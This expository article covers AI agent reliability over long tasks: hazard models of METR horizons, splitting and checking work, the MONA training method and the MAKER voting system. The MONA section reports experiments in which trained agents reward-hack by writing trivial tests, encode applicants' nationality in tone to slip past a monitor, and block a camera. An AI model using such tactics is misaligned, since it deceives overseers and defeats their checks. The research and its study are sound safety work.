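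He also noticed that people did not fit the pattern. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours. Their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. The average may also have combined strong and weak testers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

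### A hazard that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds a shape parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

P(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k).

When k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task gets longer, and when k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the constant hazard. He estimates k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Newer AI models failed less often at every task length, but their k was nearly the same as that of older models.

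For a given horizon, a lower k means a higher chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower chance on shorter ones. If an AI agent and a person both had a forty-hour horizon, the formula would give the person, whose k is lower, a 28% chance of success on a 200-hour project and the agent 16%. On a four-hour module, the agent would have an 84% chance and the person 74%.

OpenAI's research tasks also fit a falling hazard better than a constant one. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so October's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply 21% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's estimate was 35%. If the typical task falls in the middle of its bracket, the 46% and 35% rates imply a k of about 0.43, lower than in METR's tests. But researchers choose which long tasks to give an agent, and they may pick the ones they expect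 it to complete.

The choice of formula matters most when the required success rate is high. The table shows the longest task that an agent with a forty-hour horizon could complete at each success rate.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

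The table is not conclusive, because METR's own curve, a log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. According to Ord, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer than the Weibull does. Some of that difference must come from how each curve was fitted, since a Weibull and a log-logistic that agree at both 50% and 80% differ only about twofold at 99%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he thinks the main lesson is that nobody knows the 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

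If the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months and the curve kept its shape, agents would go from completing 50% of forty-hour tasks to completing 99% of them in about 22 months under a constant hazard, or about three years under a Weibull with k = 0.6. Both estimates depend on a part of the curve that the data barely covers.

### Different tasks, not different moments

METR's horizon data records how long each task takes a person and whether the agent succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. The curve compares short tasks with long tasks, so it can't show whether agents become steadier during a run. Phrases such as "the hazard falls as the task goes on" are misleading because they suggest that someone watched this happen.

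A falling hazard could mean that an agent is most likely to fail early in a job, perhaps by misreading the instructions or starting from a wrong assumption about the code. An agent that gets past this stage would be fairly unlikely to fail.

The same curve could appear even if an agent's hazard never fell as it worked. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for the agent and half are hard, and the hazard is constant within each kind. At four hours, the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, which averages 50%. At eight hours, it succeeds on 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, which averages 41%. A single constant hazard would have cut the average from 50% to 25%, so someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard had fallen. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could have this effect.

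### What splitting changes

Suppose the programmer cuts the forty-hour migration into pieces, gives each to a fresh agent, and checks nothing until the end. The migration works only if every piece is right. If the hazard is constant, cutting up the task doesn't change its chance of success. Each of four ten-hour pieces has a 0.5^0.25, or about 84%, chance of success, so the chance that all four succeed is still 50%.

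With k = 0.6, splitting the task into four lowers the chance of success. Each ten-hour piece is a quarter of the horizon, and 0.25^0.6 is about 0.435, so its chance of success is 0.5^0.435, or 74%. The chance that all four succeed is 30%, compared with 50% for a single agent doing the whole task. The chance falls because each fresh agent has to go through the risky beginning, which a single agent goes through only once. The loss is smaller when k is closer to 1. At k = 0.8, the chance that all four succeed is 40%.

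The result changes if someone checks each piece, catches every failure and has the failed pieces redone. A piece with probability p of success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the total agent work is 1/p times the length of the task. The forty-hour migration takes 2 times its length if it is left uncut, and 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times its length if it is cut into four pieces. The table gives the results for other sizes with k = 0.6.

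| Pieces | Chance that one piece is right | Chance that all are right, unchecked | Agent work if every failure is caught and redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 2 × the task |
| 4 of 10 hours | 74% | 30% | 1.35 × |
| 10 of 4 hours | 84% | 18% | 1.19 × |
| 40 of 1 hour | 93% | 5% | 1.08 × |

The whole gain from splitting a job comes from checking each piece before starting the next. With perfect checks, a failure means redoing only one piece, but without checks, smaller pieces lower the chance of success. Splitting the job into four saves 26 hours of agent work, measured in human time. At fifteen minutes per handover, it takes the programmer about 50 minutes more than handing over the whole job and redoing it when it fails. Whether the saving is worth the extra time depends on the price of agent work.

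If the hazard falls only because the data mix easy and hard tasks, the figures for k = 0.6 do not apply to any particular job. Cutting a hard eight-hour task into two four-hour pieces gives two hard pieces, each with a 10% chance of success, so both succeed 1% of the time, the same as for the uncut task. Fithian's result suggests another limit on splitting. If a 3-minute task is almost as hard for an AI as a 30-minute one, cutting a 30-minute piece into ten adds nine chances to fail and makes each piece hardly any easier.

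The calculation also assumes that the migration can be split cleanly into modules. If its ten modules were fully independent, METR would count it as a four-hour task done ten times, not as a forty-hour task. The more the modules depend on each other, the more a new agent has to learn about the previous agent's decisions, and the more errors appear only when the modules are combined. Checking each module alone would miss those errors.

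Real checks miss things even within a piece, as the 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* often did. Suppose the programmer's check misses half of all failures, whatever the size of the piece, and she has the work redone whenever she catches one. With k = 0.6, the uncut migration is right 67% of the time when she accepts it. The migration split into four pieces is right only 52% of the time, because she could miss a failure in any of the four. To match the uncut migration, her check on each piece could miss no more than about 30% of failures. That is plausible, since ten hours of work is easier to examine than forty, but the benefit of splitting depends on it.

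Redoing a failed piece may also work less well than in the table, which gives every attempt the same chance of success. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, about two thirds of its first failures would be on tasks it never completes, and a second attempt after a failure would work only about 17% of the time. The programmer would then have to change the instructions, split the piece further or do it herself. The smaller piece helps here in a way the formula leaves out, because she knows which ten hours of the work to look at.

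## People plan and short-horizon models execute: the safety proposal and its tests

METR's data gives a practical reason to cut work into pieces, if someone checks each one. Some AI alignment researchers have a different reason for keeping steps small. An agent trained only on final results may reach them by a plan that its overseer doesn't understand and wouldn't accept. An agent judged on its next step has less reason to pursue such a plan, and the overseer can inspect each step. This proposal is about training models, so it bears only indirectly on how much work a user should hand over.

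### From approved actions to supervised steps

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early version in 2014, in an essay that also appears as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. His agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, would pick the action that best achieves some final result. In chess, the approval-directed agent would play the move its overseer thinks is good, even if it could see a better one. The quality of its decisions is therefore limited by whichever is weaker, the agent or the overseer.

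Christiano suggested several ways to raise that limit. The agent only predicts the ratings, so one person could oversee many agents. The overseer can also be imaginary, with hours to spend on each decision, many assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. He expected mistakes in the setup to have mild effects, since an agent with a careless overseer would do careless work but would not pursue a wrong goal and hide it. He was cautiously optimistic that such agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, but he listed this question among his main concerns.

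Even a well-informed overseer has to choose ratings with care. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across, so it drives. To prevent this, the overseer has to rate crossing a bridge that will collapse far below waiting unnecessarily, or approve only crossings that the agent knows to be safe.

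In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research lab Ought applied similar thinking to whole systems. They distinguished outcome-based systems, in which developers adjust every part according to the final result's score, from process-based systems, in which developers break the task into short steps that make sense on their own and people supervise those steps. For example, a process-based system that advises someone on iron supplements would clarify the question, search for papers, check each study's design and risk of bias, discard weak studies and summarise the rest.

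Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred supervising process to supervising outcomes because outcomes arrive too late to train on for some of the most important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades. They also expected that a capable enough system would eventually find it easier to corrupt an outcome measure than to do well on it. But they conceded that outcome-based training is hard to resist, because developers can almost always improve a single metric by training the whole system end to end. The steps then lose their separate meanings, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

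In 2023 Christiano extended the argument to agents built from language models, which then worked mostly through steps people could understand. He thought a well-organised system of weaker models would be safer, at a given level of ability, than one stronger model, because people could more easily see what it was doing and why. One objection was that end-to-end training in complicated environments would be the fastest route to capable agents and would leave few readable steps.

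OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* gave some experimental support for supervising steps. In maths, a reward model (a model that scores answers) was much more reliable when it learned from feedback on each step. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside maths.

### How MONA changes the training objective

*Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea from Christiano and Ought to the writer Holden Karnofsky, and says people now also call it MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the method and tested it against ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions. Both methods can use feedback on each step, but they differ in how many earlier steps a reward can reinforce.

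Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected sum of all rewards to the end of the task:

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T),

where r(i) is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count less. A step that earns little now can still pay off if it sets up a large reward later. MONA removes the later terms and adds an approval reward:

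r_I(i) + r_A(i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training is short-sighted, or myopic, and the foresight comes from the overseer. An agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designer would reject, and doing so takes at least two steps, neither sufficient alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control anything after its current step, because its training doesn't depend on later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by making the current step look better to the approver than it is. They also prove that if the approval for each step exactly measured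 how well an expert could expect to do from that point, MONA would do at least as well as the expert, as scored by the environment's own reward.

### Three environments

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short Python problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The first copy could therefore cheat by writing correct but very easy tests. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, ten tests whose right answer is always "True" will accept a program that always prints "True".

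The reward for the tests had a tenth the weight of the reward for the code. The table below uses invented code scores to show how the incentive works.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the total rewards, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are equal, so the agent has no reason to prefer the trivial ones. In the experiment, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than the MONA agents but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back, where the MONA agents did better. The billing programmer runs a similar risk when she lets an agent write the tests for the invoice module and then reads only the test report.

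The second environment was a simulated loan office. The agent rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor almost never penalised it.

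The agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent called a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio "very low" but warned that the otherwise identical English applicant's tiny margin "needs careful consideration". According to the data, the correct decision was to accept the Welsh applicant and reject the English one. Swapping nationalities across the applications greatly reduced the score of the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning but left the MONA agent's score unchanged. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

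An accident in one run suggests that the monitor did not teach the agent to hide things. The researchers reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, a small grid world, allowed longer sequences. An agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move. If it blocked the camera with one box, it could push in both, and the second point would offset up to a hundred extra moves. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera.

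A fourth environment produced no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried several ways to collude, including signaling their spending limits through the size of their opening bids, but went back to bidding up to those limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attributed this to the training setup. The other three environments were designed to make a hack available and rewarding, so they show that MONA can prevent hacks but give little evidence of how often hacks would arise.

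### Between one step and the whole task

Developers can choose a method between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning by training an agent on the rewards of the next few steps and using approval to cover everything after that. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps, called the optimisation horizon, in the grid world. When the approval was accurate, agents with a one-step horizon did the intended task, and agents with long horizons learned the camera hack. When the researchers added noise to the approval, short-horizon agents became less reliable, and agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizons did the task well without learning the hack.

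That middle range may be hard to find. The researchers knew what the hack looked like and could see where it began. A developer who can't recognise a hack would see only the reward rising as the horizon grew, and wouldn't know where to stop. Looking further ahead can also lower the measured reward. In one small example from the MONA work, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a bait and ends with −91.

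The source of the approval matters too. In one version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the approver's judgement with a simulated outcome, the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the agent's summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through its tone. The researchers concluded that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer in advance, not on how it turned out. This conflicts with part of Christiano's Arbital essay, which includes hindsight among the overseer's resources. If the programmer approved each step of the migration by running the agent's plan to the end on a copy of the database and checking the result, she would bring back much of the incentive that MONA removes.

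### Training horizon and task size

The horizon a model trains on is separate from the size of the task a person later gives it. Language models train largely by predicting the next word, yet they write coherent pages. Similarly, an agent trained with MONA could accept the whole forty-hour migration, and would plan as far ahead as its approvers had rewarded planning. Conversely, the programmer could ask a model trained on the outcomes of whole projects to rewrite one query at a time. She could read every query, but the model would still have habits from long-horizon training, and like the loan monitor, she might find nothing wrong with any single step.

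MONA also doesn't make an agent more reliable over a long task. It removes a reason to cheat, but an honest agent can still misread an instruction in the second hour of a forty-hour job. METR's time horizons describe what an agent can finish, regardless of what its training rewarded.

Training and delegation both require choosing a step size. In MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps small enough to evaluate accurately and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in one. MONA offers no protection against cheating within a step. The agent that writes trivial tests over two steps could also cheat in one by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. If a training step were a whole billing module, any cheating that fits inside a module would remain possible.

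This advice resembles the DeepMind framework's rule of splitting a task until each piece can be checked. But under that rule a user has to check the work at every handover, whereas here a developer needs approvals during training and can use a model to give most of them.

### The price of understandable plans

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to perform worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, and say that almost by definition it earns less reward. Their main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw how good it was. An overseer judging moves in advance would not have approved it, so MONA would have struggled to teach the move.

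The researchers who proposed MONA do not recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They would add monitoring first, and would use MONA sooner where even rare, disguised failures are intolerable and the monitor can't be trusted to catch them all. For instance, an agent trained to earn profit on a computer might start sending malicious code by email. If its developers penalised it whenever a scanner detected the code, ordinary reinforcement learning might teach it to compress the code so that the scanner missed it.

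Short horizons also don't guarantee that a model won't cheat. It may have learned a tendency to cheat from something other than its reward, and a myopic agent may carry out the first half of a hack by chance.

### Gwern's case against tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised), Gwern argues that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs. He defines a tool as an AI that only computes and advises, leaving people to approve and carry out every action, whereas an agent acts on its own.

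Gwern's economic argument begins with speed. If one stage of a process takes up half the total time, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall rate. A programmer who spends fifteen minutes checking each of ten modules, while the agent takes ten minutes to write each one, finishes the migration in 250 minutes. An infinitely fast agent would still leave her 150 minutes of checking, so the better the agents become, the more there is to gain by removing her. His example of the end point is "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, human players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 more and more games were decided by human errors, some as trivial as a misclick.

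The other half of the argument is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. An agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should match the best tool and beat it wherever acting helps. Gwern thinks acting helps almost everywhere, including in learning. A system that chooses which data to study, how long to work on a hard input or which experiment to run next will learn more from the same effort. AlphaGo reached professional strength by imitating human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern accepts that law, fear of disaster and unusual circumstances may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

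The speed argument applies less to MONA than to having a person approve each action. With MONA, the oversight happens during training, so the finished agent can run without waiting for anyone. The intelligence argument applies directly, because MONA is designed to give up plans that the overseer can't follow.

Several of Gwern's examples have little to do with delegation, however. When a network chooses which part of an image to examine more closely, nobody loses oversight of anything important. A developer could allow all of these choices and still require approval before an agent deletes a database. Many arrangements are possible between a system that only gives advice and one that runs a project alone. Gwern also lists a contrary view by the researcher Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler doesn't dismiss the danger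 from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of those concerns is "assumed, not debated".

The two sides also disagree about how good the reward is. In Go the reward is perfect because the rules settle who has won, so whatever AlphaGo discovered that helped it win was an improvement. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward is faulty, an incomprehensible strategy may be brilliant or may exploit the fault, and the overseer can't always tell which. Gwern's proof that an agent never does worse than a tool holds only for the measure the agent is trained on.

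### What recent evidence bears on

The recent growth in large requests to Codex supports Gwern's prediction about demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that companies build agents because users want them and doing so makes business sense. But human involvement hasn't become the liability it was in advanced chess. OpenAI's researchers still often step in on their agents' longer tasks, although the company's figures don't show how many of those interventions help.

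The claim that agents trained on outcomes will also do better work has weaker support. MONA's coding environment is a small counterexample, since the agents that earned more reward wrote worse programs. METR also found a gap between automatic tests and its own judgement of whole pieces of work, which is further evidence against the claim. But that gap doesn't show that training on approved steps would produce better work, because METR compared only grading methods.

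The evidence for MONA also comes from a grid world and from two-step tasks with a model that is now old. Farquhar and colleagues left it to later work to find which kinds of approval best balance safety and creativity in realistic settings. To measure how much MONA would reduce the quality of work on a job like the migration, researchers would have to train two copies of one strong model, one on whole outcomes and one on approved steps, and have people as well as automatic tests grade the copies' work on long projects.

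## A million-step puzzle solved one move at a time

METR's data suggest that splitting a job helps only if each piece is checked before the next one starts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, used separate calls to a language model for each move of a puzzle, and a program chose the move by a vote among several replies. It made more than a million moves in a row without an error. Most of the team works at the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company.

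### One call per move

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023 and twenty take at least 1,048,575.

Researchers at Apple had asked reasoning models to write out all the moves in one go. The models did well with five or six disks, but Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that they failed completely at about eight. Small error rates are enough to explain this, since a model that gets 99% of moves right makes its first mistake after about a hundred moves on average.

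Each model call in MAKER receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and a program copies both into the next call's prompt, which contains no other history.

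The program requests the same move several times and accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by k votes. With k = 3, the first three replies settle a move if they all match. If one of them is wrong, the right answer needs four votes. Replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

The program also discards any reply that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and asks again. An earlier version repaired the formatting instead, but Meyerson and colleagues found that long or malformed replies were often a sign of confused reasoning. The error rate was roughly 1 in 1,000 for short replies and 1 in 10 for those past about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model overlooked that disk 1 lay on top of disk 2, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and kept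 going over them until it reached the token limit.

### How votes turn into reliability

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for the vote. The right answer then reaches a lead of k first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A run of s moves succeeds only if every vote does, so its chance of success is

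P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If p is 99%, each vote is 99 times as likely to go to the right answer as to the wrong one. A four-vote lead is then 99⁴, or about 96 million, times as likely to belong to the right answer as to the wrong one. The table gives the formulas' results for the 20-disk puzzle at this accuracy.

| Required lead, k | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right | Replies needed |
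|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | Practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | Practically zero | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 99% | 4.3 million |
| 5 | 99.99% | 5.3 million |

To reach a target probability t for the whole run, the lead k must be at least ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. At an accuracy p of 99%, each extra vote of lead allows a task about 99 times longer. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, the required lead is three votes for a thousand steps, four for a million and six for a billion.

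The total cost is approximately

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)),

where c is the price of one reply and v is the share of replies that the program does not discard. The term 2p − 1 is there because each valid reply increases the right answer's lead by that much on average. Since k grows so slowly, the cost of the whole run grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues also worked out the cost if each call made several moves. Two replies would then agree only if all their moves agreed, and the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. At 99% accuracy per move, blocks of ten moves would cost about 9% more than single moves, blocks of a hundred about twice as much, and blocks of a thousand about 17,000 times as much. The extra cost is small until blocks are so long that most replies contain an error. The formula leaves out the saving from sending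 the prompt fewer times, which would favor longer blocks. It also assumes the same accuracy per move in long replies, although models tend to make more errors as their context grows, which would favor shorter ones.

### The models and the run

Before the full run, the team measured the accuracy of several commercial models and five open models on a sample of moves. This was cheap because the strategy fixes the correct move in every position. Each model's error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Among the commercial models, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, was the cheapest for solving the puzzle. The team estimated that it saved thousands of dollars over the other commercial models. The open model gpt-oss-20B, at 20 cents per million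 output tokens, would have cost even less, but the team used gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable over millions of calls.

For a 95% chance of success with this model, the formula gave k = 3, which required at least 3.1 million replies. The vast majority of moves needed only the first three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The right answer was to move disk 2. Many replies instead misread the list of disks on one peg, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13. These replies agreed on the move but put disk 13 in different places in the new position, so the program counted them as two answers. Had it counted them as one, the vote would have been closer. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that merging different wrong answers into one can never help the right answer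 win.

### What made it possible

The main condition, as Meyerson and colleagues informally state it, is that at each step the model must be likely to produce a correct answer, and no wrong answer may be more likely. Three things helped meet it. The prompt included the strategy, so the model did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Each step had one short correct answer, which a program could compare letter by letter. The errors were also nearly independent. When the team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times.

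Even here, the votes were not fully independent. When the program accepted long replies and repaired their formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than expected by chance. Discarding such replies removed some of these double errors.

Shared errors matter because adding votes does not remove them. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with nine workers that usually err independently but, with probability q, enter a shared failure state with a different error rate. If most workers are wrong in that state, adding workers cannot bring the vote's error rate much below q. Even a tiny q is serious in a million-step task. If the model gave a particular wrong answer more often than the right one on one move in a million, a run of the 20-disk puzzle would include at least one such move 65% of the time, and a larger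 k would make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

### Software, office work and research

Some programming work resembles the puzzle. In the billing migration, each rewritten query can be clearly tested by checking whether it returns the same rows as the old one. But two correct queries can be worded differently, so a vote that requires exact matches would split the correct votes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Running the queries is a better check where possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this approach for any behaviour that can be checked by running code, leaving only matters of judgment to people or tested model graders.

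In software, the weaker assumption is that agents' errors are independent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of several agents that all produce the same nonexistent command-line option and outvote the agent with the right one. It also cites a result in which voting scored up to 32.3 percentage points lower than picking a correct answer from the candidates would have, though no other study has confirmed that figure. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that the majority failed in 23 of 55 cases with coding agents, and presents this as evidence that the workers' failures were not independent.

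Rule-based office work meets more of the conditions. To determine the value-added tax on a sale, a clerk follows a procedure set by law to arrive at a rate or an exemption. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, keeps the chain of decisions fixed and varies how many AI workers share it. According to the study, errors in such chains are rarely independent, because a wrong classification of the goods can distort the later decisions on jurisdiction, rate and exemption. Voting on the classification before moving on would prevent this if most replies were correct.

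Research fits the method worst. Much of the work is finding a plan, and many steps have no short answer to vote on. On a hard question, the most common answer may also be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that if any wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the right answer becomes nearly certain to lose as votes accumulate. By MAKER's formula, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%.

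### When nobody supplies the steps

Meyerson and colleagues tested a first extension of the method on multiplication. One group of agents proposes ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, another votes on the proposals, and they repeat this until the pieces are small enough to solve. More agents then solve the pieces and vote on how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was given and 95% of the six-digit pairs. This is only a mild test of whether models can find a good way to split up an unfamiliar job, because people have long known how to split up a multiplication.

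*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a coding workflow that also uses small tasks but relies on a model to divide the work. A main agent splits each stage into narrow tasks for new subagents. As in MAKER, a clean context keeps one task's mistakes from influencing the next.

A new agent also lacks whatever the previous one failed to pass on. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026), a planner splits a simulated household task between an explorer, which finds an object, and an executor, which handles it. The explorer has to report little more than "egg 2, countertop 1". In a shopping task, one agent searches and another chooses from its summary of products, prices and options, so the second agent never sees details the summary omits. Towers of Hanoi avoids this problem because the disk positions and the last move are all the next call needs. An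 unfinished program can't be described so compactly. The agent rewriting the refund module may need to know why an earlier agent stored amounts with four decimals.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the general design. It argues that cross-checking at each level can keep errors near zero through a very long chain of steps, and counts MAKER's structure as an example. But the theory assumes logically sound checks, whereas MAKER relies on repeated sampling.

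### Objections to the puzzle

A few lines of ordinary code can solve Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test how far language models can scale and didn't need the solution, which is a fair defence of the experiment. In practice, though, when every step follows a fixed rule and has one right answer, a programmer can often write the rule as code and avoid paying for three million replies. The method is most useful where a step requires reading ordinary language but still has a definite answer, such as sorting invoices by the kind of goods they describe.

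Another objection is that most real work tolerates a few errors, so requiring zero errors makes the problem needlessly hard. The team answers that some safety-critical systems do not tolerate any, and that a strict standard exposes rare errors that an average score would hide, a point that move 10,241 supports.

They have a weaker answer to the objection that voting corrects slips but not shared misunderstandings. They propose rewording the prompt between votes or mixing different models, which might make errors less alike. Filtering can also help when a program can recognise some wrong answers. On one word task, *From Discovery to Decision* raised the accuracy of voting from 74.2% to 92.2% by removing replies that failed an exact check, which corrected 69 of 384 answers and made no correct answer wrong. The team says it is still an open question whether some important problems cannot be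 divided into easy enough steps.

### People as planners

The models worked on one move at a time, but after starting the run, a person had no decision to make until more than a million moves were complete. Splitting the task this finely took no human time per piece, because a program compared the replies and the extra votes cost only money. Checking each move for even one second would have taken a person 291 hours.

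Before the run, people chose the strategy, defined a step as one move, decided what each call should see, wrote the program that discards bad replies, and measured the model's accuracy to set k. Cognizant therefore describes MAKER as executing "a known plan" and names planning and idea generation as the next step. Meyerson and colleagues argue that such narrow steps are also safer, since developers can restrict what each call sees and does, and using several independent calls per step makes collusion harder. These limits do not protect against a bad plan, because the calls would have voted for the wrong moves just as reliably if the strategy had been wrong.

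The plan for Towers of Hanoi also takes unusually little work to write. Its two rules work for any even number of disks, so the rules a person writes for four disks also work for twenty. Some parts of the billing migration are similar, such as converting every date to a new format, where one rule from the programmer could cover hundreds of queries. But how to round refunds, which customer records to merge and when to delete the old database are separate decisions, and a longer project would have more of them.

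## Developers who split their work and developers who hand it over whole

Unlike the people who ran MAKER, who knew how to divide the puzzle before the first model call, a programmer with a vague bug report usually doesn't know in advance how to divide the job. What she gains by splitting it therefore depends on how well she can divide it and check the parts. Researchers have observed and surveyed people doing this kind of work, and their results favour splitting, though the evidence has large gaps. The results also show how much people dislike the supervision.

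### Nineteen developers and 33 issues

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 professionals at Microsoft using Cursor's coding agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in early 2025. The developers worked on open issues (unresolved bug reports and feature requests) in open-source projects they had already contributed to. Sessions lasted about an hour, and the researchers looked for issues that developers could finish in that time. They counted an issue as resolved if the developer would submit the result for review, either immediately or after some setup or testing outside the session. The developers resolved 16 of 29 issues, not counting four others that they dropped for unrelated reasons.

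Some developers gave the agent the whole issue description and asked for a fix, which Kumar and colleagues call the one-shot strategy. Others divided the issue themselves, gave the agent one sub-task at a time, and moved on when satisfied with each result.

| | Whole issue at once | One sub-task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 38% | 83% |
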